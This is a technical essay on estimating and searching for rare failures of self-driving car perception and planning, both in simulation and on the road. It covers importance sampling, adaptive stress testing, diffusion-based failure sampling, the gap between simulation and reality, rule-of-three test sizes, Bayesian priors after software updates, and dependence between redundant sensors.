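Recorded drives contain few failures of a good system, so developers look for more of them in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and a computer can repeat a scene thousands of times with small changes. The simplest method is to draw those changes at random, each as often as it occurs on the road, and count the crashes. If each of *n* runs ends in a crash with probability *p*, the tester can expect *np* crashes, and chance typically shifts that count by about its square root. Estimating the crash rate to within about 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 crashes, because the square root of 100 is 10. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that requires about 100 million runs.

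Even then, the estimate will fall within 10 per cent of the truth only about two times in three. Getting that close 95 per cent of the time takes about 384 million runs. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) gives a more conservative formula, which does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve and requires 2 billion runs.

Faster methods steer the simulation toward failure. A guide from the Stanford AI Lab separates three goals for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method can be excellent at finding a failure yet provide no estimate of how probable failure is.

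### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous circumstances more common in the test than on the road and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of meeting circumstances *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) the probability of meeting them in the test. Each run gets a weight, *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimated failure probability is

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *f*(*xᵢ*),

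where *N* is the number of runs and *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The correction works because circumstances *x* turn up in a share *q*(*x*) of the runs and count *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) each time. The *q* cancels, so on average the sum gives the failure probability on the road.

Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses in low sun. This happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the car then fails 1 time in 100, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. The tester draws half of 20,000 runs from this situation and half from ordinary traffic. About 100 runs fail, a raw rate of 0.5 per cent. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by the situation's share of ordinary traffic divided by its share of the test runs, which is about 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Random sampling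 would need about 100 million runs to give the same precision.

This only worked because the tester knew where the failures were. Runs from ordinary traffic have a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected failure among them would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If the tester had left out ordinary traffic, the estimate would have omitted such failures without any warning. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends always including some ordinary runs. If their share is 1 − *α*, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*), which also makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability.

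Long runs are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios from every moment at which the test changes something. Over 100 such moments, a ratio of 1.1 each time gives a weight of about 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so a few runs can dominate the result. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer report that existing versions of the method do not scale to long sequences with many variables (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

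Feng, Sun and colleagues tackled this problem in an influential 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They taught simulated vehicles when to make a dangerous manoeuvre using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Almost nothing in normal traffic has any bearing on a crash, so they threw out the uneventful moments, more than 99 per cent of the total, and trained on the rest.

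On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed in 0.32 per cent of the resulting hostile runs. In normal simulated traffic it crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs. The raw crash rate from the hostile runs was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted estimate agreed with the rate in normal traffic. Estimating that rate to within about 30 per cent took 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other.

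One of the training schemes they tried produced an estimate that was too low, which shows how easily a badly chosen *q* can give a misleading estimate. They mainly varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, and did not vary weather or lighting, so the results concern planning much more than perception.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of fairly common events. It needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) describes the procedure.

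The tester might begin with 1,000 random runs and find that in the closest 100 the gap was under 4 metres. The program makes small random changes to those 100 runs and keeps only results that stay under 4 metres, until it has 1,000 runs of this kind. The closest tenth of these set a new threshold, perhaps 2.5 metres. The thresholds keep falling until they reach zero, which is a collision. The failure probability is the product of the steps:

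*P* = *P*(under 4 m) × *P*(under 2.5 m, given under 4 m) × … × *P*(collision, given the last threshold).

Six steps, each with a probability of one tenth, give a probability of one in a million. If all runs were independent, about 5,400 per step, or 32,000 altogether, would match the precision of 100 million random runs. Runs descended from the same ancestor resemble each other, so more runs are needed in practice.

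The method is worthwhile only for rare events. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested a similar method on a driving system and found that random testing was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. For the rarest events, the similar method reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) identifies measuring the distance to failure as one of the main problems. This is probably harder for perception than for driving. The gap between two cars shrinks gradually, but a detector might go from a confident detection to none when the sun drops by a degree, with no run that scores as a near miss. Because the program continues from the runs closest to failure, it can also end up finding one kind of failure and missing the others. Helal and Elvira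 found this weakness in an earlier version and designed their own to avoid it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls the disturbances in a simulation, and the driving system reacts to them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 40 km/h, 35 metres from a crosswalk, as a pedestrian starts to cross. At each moment, the program chooses how the pedestrian moves and how wrong the car's sensors are.

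The rewards steer the program toward plausible crashes. While the run continues, each disturbance brings a penalty, which is larger for less likely disturbances. A collision ends the run with no further penalty. If the run ends without a collision, the program receives a very large penalty. In this example, that penalty grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, so that the program learns early in training to bring them together.

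The penalty for a disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a lower total penalty means a more probable sequence of disturbances. The search ranks all runs that end in a crash above those that don't, with the most probable crashes first.

AST has also been used outside driving. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how AST found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and how the results became part of the system's certification case.

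Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall. They also point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. But this limit applies to each failure separately, not to their total, so a million different failures, each slightly less likely than the most likely one, could still make the car very dangerous.

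### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) tries to produce the full variety of failures, in the proportions in which they would occur. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise step by step into something resembling its training data. Here the data are sequences of disturbances. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe the algorithm:

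1. Draw random disturbance sequences, simulate each one and score how close it came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that, for example, the worst half of the runs fall below.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate a sequence for any requested score.
4. Request sequences with scores between the threshold and outright failure, and simulate them to get their true scores.
5. Lower the threshold, retrain on all sequences so far that fall below it, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

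Checking the results required real failures for comparison. In one test, a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors, collecting 1,000 of these took 2 billion random runs, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core. After training, 91 per cent of AST's runs made the lander miss its pad, compared with 67 per cent for DiFS. But AST had learned to cause a narrow kind of failure, and only 3 per cent of the real failures had an AST failure close to them, compared with 88 per cent for DiFS.

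DiFS also leaves gaps in coverage. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model on traffic scenarios and measured the same kind of coverage. The model reached 0.80 in one comparison but only 0.43 in another, where an older method reached 0.24.

### A commercial truck planner

Until recently, researchers had tried AST and DiFS almost entirely on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies both to the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. Torc supported the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

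In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. At every time step, the researchers added an error to the true position of the nearest vehicle and passed the result to the planner, without simulating camera or lidar data. They drew the errors from a bell curve that widened with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviation was 2 metres along the road and 22.5 centimetres across it.

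With random errors, a standard textbook driver model collided in 40.1 per cent of runs, while Torc's planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The 2,000 runs took 26 hours, so 100 million would take one machine about 150 years. The researchers then trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each and tested them on 300 more.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
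|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely sequence of errors, so the collisions that DiFS found were far more plausible than AST's. The comparison is rough because a run's log-probability also depends on how long it lasts. AST's collisions were more violent, with an average squared speed difference 43 per cent higher.

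Neither percentage is the probability that the truck will crash. The 94.6 per cent measures how reliably a program can cause a collision after being trained to do so. In preliminary trials with the same planner, raising AST's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each run, from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut its collision rate from 96 to 3 per cent. Turning the results into a failure probability would require weighting each collision, as Feng and colleagues did, but despite its title the paper reports no weighted estimate. The 2,000 clean runs don't establish the probability either, because a planner that crashed on average once in 1,000 runs would still complete 2,000 without a collision about one time in seven.

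AST kept finding variations on one pattern because it isn't rewarded for finding others. Once a sequence of errors reliably causes a collision, trying a different sequence risks the large penalty for a run that ends without a collision. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, to examine 300 of AST's collisions. The sideways errors followed a similar course across the collisions, while the errors along the road varied more and formed three clusters.

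A collision required an error to the left, but AST first pushed the perceived vehicle to the right, which served no purpose. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the trained program still caused a collision in all 200 runs. Typical error sequences reconstructed from the clusters also caused collisions in every scenario they tried. This helps an engineer reproduce a fault and check the repair, but it does not help her find new faults.

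DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. (Nine in 300 is 3.0 per cent, slightly below the reported figure.) The researchers calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each collision. Four required more than its maximum of 7 metres per second squared, so the researchers classed those as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

This is a sensible check. Li and colleagues use the term "false rejection" for tests that fail a vehicle in a situation it had no physical means of handling, and search programs are good at creating such tests. But the division between the two groups is less clear than it looks. Required braking rises steeply as a gap closes, and here it passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Some of the four "unavoidable" collisions may have been avoidable a second or two earlier. The planner was also acting on false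 positions in all nine collisions, so attributing five of them to it shows only that the truck still had enough braking power in those cases.

Nine collisions are also weak evidence that DiFS finds a wide variety of failures. It had 1,000 simulations to learn from here, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in its original tests. The experiment does show that both methods can find collisions in a commercial planner using fewer runs than random testing, which found none. This is true even if the training runs are included, but not if the roughly 4,500 runs used to tune AST are.

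Warner and colleagues specified the perception errors instead of measuring them on real sensors. They treat the bell curve as an upper bound on what the perception system may get wrong, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument only works if real errors have the same form. Scoring a run by adding up log-probabilities treats each error as independent of the last, but real perception errors persist, as the clustered misses in low sun illustrate. If a vehicle is 50 metres ahead and a detector places it a metre too far away for three seconds, the error in each frame is only half the standard deviation along the road, yet independent errors would almost never produce that sequence. The experiment also left out misses, false detections and wrong labels.

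### Four kinds of simulator

A search for failures in simulation also exploits the simulator's errors. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. A simulator that makes driving easier than it is in reality hides failures and creates false confidence. One that makes driving harder, or is unrealistic in some other way, produces false alarms, and engineers spend time fixing problems that exist only in the simulator. The paper cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on physical vehicles.

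Simulators for perception differ mainly in where their sensor data come from.

| Simulator | Source of sensor data | Freedom to change the scene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed log | A real drive | Almost none | The recording does not react to the car |
| Game engine | Hand-built 3D models | Complete | Surfaces and light look artificial |
| Reconstructed scene | A real drive, redrawn from new viewpoints | Close to the recorded route | Gaps where no sensor looked |
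| Generative world model | A network trained on video and driving data | Very wide | It can invent details that nobody can check |

Replaying recorded sensor data is the most faithful way to test perception in simulation, because the data are real. But once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded frames no longer match what it would see. Uber's replay of the Tempe drive could show when the new software would have started to brake, but not what the sensors would have recorded after that.

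Game engines such as CARLA solve this by drawing every frame from scratch, and they also supply perfect labels, but their images are less realistic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated camera images with real ones on a scale where 1 means identical, and measured 0.21 for scenes with obstacles and 0.23 for lanes. An end-to-end driving model behaved worse with the simulated images, even in ordinary situations. Mixed reality, which combines a physical vehicle with virtual elements, came closer to the real data for both camera and lidar. The vehicle's typical operating range was only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the figures are weak evidence about a full-size car, but the direction of the result is plausible.

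Reconstruction builds a simulated scene from a recording of a real drive. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from a new viewpoint. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recorded drives into scenes that run in the CARLA simulator, and compares splatting with CARLA's own graphics. Splatting produced images closer to the recordings, and a camera-based driving model behaved more as it had on the real road. The evaluation covered a single urban driving scenario.

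Reconstruction works badly for views that the original car didn't record, such as the side of a parked van that comes into view only when the simulated car swerves into the next lane. A generative world model fills such gaps with what it has learned from other footage. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

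Generated scenes are useful for testing because no fleet will record many elephants, but it is harder to know how well a pass in simulation predicts performance on the road. Waymo presents the ability to simulate things its fleet has never observed as the model's main strength, yet those scenes have no real lidar recordings to compare with the generated ones. If the model generates an elephant with unusually clear lidar echoes, the detector will pass a test that it might fail with a real elephant. The Decoder noted that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

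A scene that an engineer requests in words also has no known frequency. Without *p*(*x*), the engineer can't calculate an importance weight, so even a thousand generated scenes can't give a failure rate, though they can reveal faults. World models currently seem most useful for finding candidate failures, which the engineer should then try to reproduce with staged scenes and real sensors.

### Comparing errors on matched scenes

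A simulator is trustworthy only if the perception system makes the same errors on its images as on real ones, which similar appearance doesn't guarantee. To check that the errors match, the developer takes a recorded scene, builds a simulated copy with every object and camera in the same place, runs the same model on both and compares the results object by object.

The comparison has to be this detailed because averages can agree by accident. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the recordings and 50 of the same 1,000 in the simulated copies, a miss rate of 5 per cent in both. If only five pedestrians are missed in both, the simulator predicts the real misses barely better than chance, which would give an overlap of two or three. A search in that simulator would mostly find pedestrians whom the detector catches in the recordings, and would overlook most of those it misses.

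*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) applies a demanding version of this test. It reconstructs each scene from the front camera alone, draws the view from the front-left camera, and measures how well a detector's results on the drawn image agree with its results on the real image from that position. The paper's new method produced closer agreement than the alternatives it was compared with, but that doesn't establish whether the agreement is close enough for a safety test.

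Even when a model's outputs match on a real image and its simulated version, the reasons for them may differ. The model could get the steering angle right because of the lane markings in the real image and because of an artefact in the sky in the simulated one. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by searching for a small change to each image that shifts the model's output by a fixed amount. The pixels that have to change form a map of the evidence that matters most to the output. If the maps for the real and simulated images differ, the model used different evidence in each.

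The researchers tested ten image generators on scenes from KITTI and its computer-generated version, Virtual KITTI 2, using three models that predict steering, drivable area and lane lines. Similarity in appearance or output correlated only weakly at best, and inconsistently, with similarity in evidence. In a separate check, the researchers introduced a known difference in the evidence, which their method detected but a comparison of outputs did not. The same pattern held for two scenes that the generators had not seen in training.

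This is a good reason to distrust a simulator validated only by matching outputs, but the method has its own uncertainties. Safaei and colleagues describe the maps as noisy and sensitive to settings. Using the measure to improve the image generators brought no advantage on this benchmark. Their three models predict road features, so the method remains untested on pedestrian detection. A tester would most like to know whether a simulator with better-matching maps finds more of the failures that happen on the road, and nobody has shown that it does.

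Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality in testing. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. Even measuring both does not establish that a flaw in the simulated images changed a test's result. Developers should check a simulator for each claim they use it to support, because good agreement with reality on parked cars in daylight does not show that its results for pedestrians at night are reliable.

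### Failures outside the model of the world

Every method described here searches only the circumstances that a person or a training set has made possible. If the simulator gives a circumstance zero probability, importance sampling gives it zero weight, subset simulation never reaches it, and neither AST nor DiFS can produce it, regardless of computing power.

In the truck experiment, the search could only move the nearest vehicle. However long it ran, it could not have discovered that the planner mishandles an object whose label keeps changing, which was the flaw behind the Tempe crash. A search that varied labels over time might have found that flaw quickly, but someone would first have had to think of varying them. Similarly, a simulation cannot reproduce the failure in which reflective strips defeated two cars' pedestrian braking if its renderer treats the strips as pale cloth, however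 the lights and clothing are arranged.

Generative world models widen the search because they are trained on far more footage than any one fleet has recorded. They are still limited by what that footage contains and how well they translate it into sensor data. A simulated burning van may look right on camera while the effect of its smoke on the lidar is wrong.

Developers can measure part of this blind spot by taking road failures that weren't used to build the simulator and checking whether the search could have generated each one, and whether the perception system also fails in the simulated version. If the simulator can't represent most of these failures, developers should extend it before searching further. Reproducing most of them would be encouraging, but the test covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened and been noticed.

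## How much evidence a low failure rate requires

Searching in simulation can uncover failures, but a claim that a car misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians also needs evidence from real encounters, on the road or on a test track. The number of encounters needed depends on the claimed rate and how sure the developer wants to be, and it is large even if the system makes no mistakes during the test.

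### The rule of three

If a perception system misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a system as bad as *p* sets this equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Equivalently, *n* encounters without a miss give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons for *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a rate of 3 per cent.

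Showing that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 encounters without a miss. If a pedestrian enters the car's path once per 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, that means 30 million hours of driving. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good systems. The tester can allow one or two, but then needs more encounters to keep the same 5 per cent limit.

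| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

The tester has to choose the number of encounters and the number of misses allowed before starting. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that extending a test after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. If a tester plans 30,000 encounters, sees one miss and carries on to 47,400, a system exactly at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting the stopping rules for any number of failures in advance. Betschinske and colleagues find that these tests mainly help by avoiding restarts and rarely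 shorten the minimum test.

Lower confidence makes the test shorter. ISO 21448 gives the same formula for test distance, but its example uses 67 per cent confidence, which replaces the 3 in 3/*p* with 1.1. The standard sets no minimum confidence level, so a developer who reports a bound without one omits an important part of the claim.

### RAND's 275 million miles

RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to whole cars in 2016. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 divided by the human rate, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports it from RAND's study.

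RAND also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far more driving, 8.8 billion miles. That precision requires about 96 deaths, because when 96 are expected, the actual count falls within about 20 per cent of that number 95 times in 100. RAND's assumed fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles and about 13 years to cover the shorter distance given earlier.

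Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. He is right that the number of years depends on an arbitrary fleet size, but the required mileage is the same for any fleet, and 100,000 cars would already be a mass deployment. If those cars were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over those miles.

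Waymo's 200 million miles are close to RAND's shorter distance. However, Waymo drove them with a succession of software versions, and the national death rate would have to be adjusted to Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) before a comparison.

Testing a car's rate of less severe accidents takes less driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the accident rate of an average German driver at around 1 per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a car matches this rate takes 300,000 accident-free hours, which RAND's 100 cars could drive in about four months. But a low rate of minor accidents is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could be excellent at avoiding bumps in car parks and still fail to detect pedestrians on dark roads.

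Evidence about perception also costs more per mile than evidence about crashes, because someone has to check whether the system missed anyone. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated the cost of a direct test for Germany in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Their most favourable case required 1.5 trillion images. It assumed one labelled image every 10 metres and a car ten times safer than a human driver, with half the permitted risk reserved for perception. Labelling the images by hand would have cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling would cost less, but the labels would contain the labelling model's errors.

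### Shortening the test

Nearly all of the 30 million hours in the pedestrian example are spent waiting for pedestrians. A developer can avoid most of that wait by measuring two rates separately, as Betschinske and colleagues describe. Recordings from ordinary cars show how often a pedestrian enters the lane, and staged encounters show how often perception misses one. Multiplying the two rates gives the expected number of misses per hour.

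Each estimate has its own chance of being wrong, and in the worst case these chances add up. To be 95 per cent confident in the result, the developer can allow 2.5 per cent for each. Since −ln(0.025) is about 3.7, the perception test needs 37,000 encounters without a failure instead of 30,000, but each takes seconds instead of 1,000 hours. The staged pedestrians must vary in the same way as those on the road.

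Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways of reducing test driving and concluded that none could fully replace it. They also quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that self-driving cars need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. That much testing would be far too little on its own, so most of the evidence would have to come from other sources.

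### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Strictly, any change to the model resets the count to zero. If a fleet of 1,000 cars driving nonstop gets new software every two months, each version meets about 1,460 pedestrians in its path. Detecting all of them would show a miss rate of at most 1 in 490.

Replaying recordings recovers much of the loss. Werling and colleagues store the raw sensor data from track experiments so that they can run each new software version on it. Engineers can then test a new model on 30,000 old encounters overnight. But once they have used the misses to improve the model, those encounters are no longer a fair test of it, so the developer needs a steady supply of encounters that nobody has used for tuning. New sensors also require new recordings.

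Bayesian methods can give partial credit to earlier evidence. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what is already known about the miss rate, and updates it with each new result. For example, the developer might treat experience with the previous version as equivalent to 25,000 clean encounters with the new one. Another 5,000 clean encounters would then lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

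The update may have made perception worse. Suppose the new version misses 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. It would have a 1 in 400 chance of passing a fresh test of 30,000 encounters, but more than a 1 in 3 chance of getting through 5,000 encounters without a miss. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably, and that there is no standard method for deciding how much weight to give old evidence.

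Even a prior meant to express no knowledge affects the result. A flat prior, which treats every miss rate as equally plausible, again requires about 30,000 encounters. Jeffreys' prior, also common, puts more weight near zero and requires only about 19,200. This reduction comes only from the choice of prior and doesn't make pedestrians any safer, so Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify another.

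*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes the opposite view, arguing that analysts should be "candid" rather than conservative and put everything they know into the prior, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. That is sensible for a developer's own decisions, but the flat prior is safer for a regulator, who can't easily check what the developer claims to have known beforehand.

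However, some prior belief is unavoidable. Suppose a car's miss rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 5,000, and it then completes 10,000 encounters without a miss. An engineer who initially gave the better rate a 50 per cent chance should now give it 87 per cent. One who started at 90 per cent should rise to 98 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent should rise only to 43 per cent. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote Popov's study, made this point in the exchange with Jones. He defended RAND's logic but thought it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that careful development has already justified. He and Bev Littlewood had argued in 1993 that for airliners, with a target of one accident per billion hours, test flights before certification add almost nothing to that confidence.

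### Three sensors instead of one

Redundancy reduces the evidence needed because the developer can test each sensor against a much weaker requirement. If two sensors fail independently and the car brakes when either detects the pedestrian, each can miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and the pair still misses only 1 in 10,000. If the permitted 5 per cent error is split equally between them, each sensor needs about 370 encounters without a miss.

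BMW's car brakes when two of its three channels detect an obstacle, so a single false detection can't stop it. In the earlier example from Werling and colleagues, the channels missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, which gave estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when at least two channels miss:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

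The last term corrects for the triple counting of cases in which all three channels miss. Testing the complete system as a black box would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the evidence needed by a factor of about 100.

The figure of 1.1 in 100,000 is an average prediction, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound. If the tester enters the 95 per cent upper bound for each channel (about 3, 4.7 and 6.3 in 1,000), the result is about 6 in 100,000. This is probably too pessimistic, because all three channels are unlikely to be as bad as their bounds at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way. A developer should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the whole system at once, instead of multiplying the separate bounds.

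### When sensors fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one circumstance makes several of them fail together. Suppose each channel misses 2 in 1,000 pedestrians and 5 per cent of those misses affect all the channels at once. The shared misses alone are then 0.05 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000, which is about nine times BMW's predicted figure and the most the requirement allows.

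The 5 per cent is an illustrative assumption. Werling and colleagues mention models based on such a shared fraction, but note that it is hard to estimate from rare failures.

Sensors can fail together without influencing each other. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and only in fog. Fog accounts for 1 per cent of encounters, and in fog each sensor misses one pedestrian in ten. Both then miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times the rate that independence would predict. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing even one double miss.

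If engineers suspect that sensor failures share a cause, Werling and colleagues recommend testing the sensors separately with and without it and combining the results. They name one cause that is less obvious than fog, which is that radar and lidar software both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, so both may overlook a stopped car.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that measuring the dependence between two channels' failures well enough to correct for it takes a lot of data. If each channel fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both fail with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For channels that each miss 1 in 100, a correlation of just 0.01 doubles the rate of double misses. Showing that the correlation is no higher than that takes about 27,000 encounters, almost as many as testing the complete system directly. Redundancy still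 makes the car safer, but it is hard to prove how much with data alone.

The case for independence must therefore rest partly on engineering. BMW trains its three channels on separate datasets and checks the shared development tools for errors that could affect all of them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares several learned models and excludes any whose output deviates too far from the rest. If most of the models have the same blind spot, the system might exclude the one that is right. The system also has a backup without machine learning, which groups lidar points and sorts the groups by size and shape. The backup can't inherit a gap in the training data, although dirt on the lidar would still affect it.

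A network that combines all the sensors' data before it looks for objects counts as a single channel in these calculations. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises this common design because it provides overlapping views that are not independent. It proposes one channel that drives with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar, so that either can take over.

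Networks that combine camera and lidar data depend on both. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that these detectors perform substantially worse when either input is missing or corrupted. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), whose training included missing sensors, kept 85.2 per cent of its mean average precision without cameras but only 67.3 per cent without lidar.

### How dependent the failures are

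In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes from nuScenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results let us compare the share of objects that both detectors missed with the share expected if their misses were independent.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
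|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

At every distance, the two detectors miss together more often than they would if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, the correlation between their misses works out to about 0.16. If two sensors that each miss 2 in 1,000 had the same correlation, they would miss together about 3 times in 10,000, roughly 80 times the independent rate.

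That is not a reliable estimate for a real car. The miss rates are high because Cao and colleagues counted objects in single frames, including ones that were largely hidden, and treated a badly placed box as a miss. Hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which explains some of the correlation. A tracker would also recover many of these objects a moment later. But the analysis left out weather and lighting, which could make the sensors fail together more often. It also left out radar.

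Adding radar should make sensor failures more independent than adding a second optical sensor would, because darkness and bad weather affect radar less and it tends to make different errors. For example, reflected radio waves can produce ghost objects, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that researchers have mostly studied faults in one sensor at a time. They have also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, which could help developers test combinations of faults.

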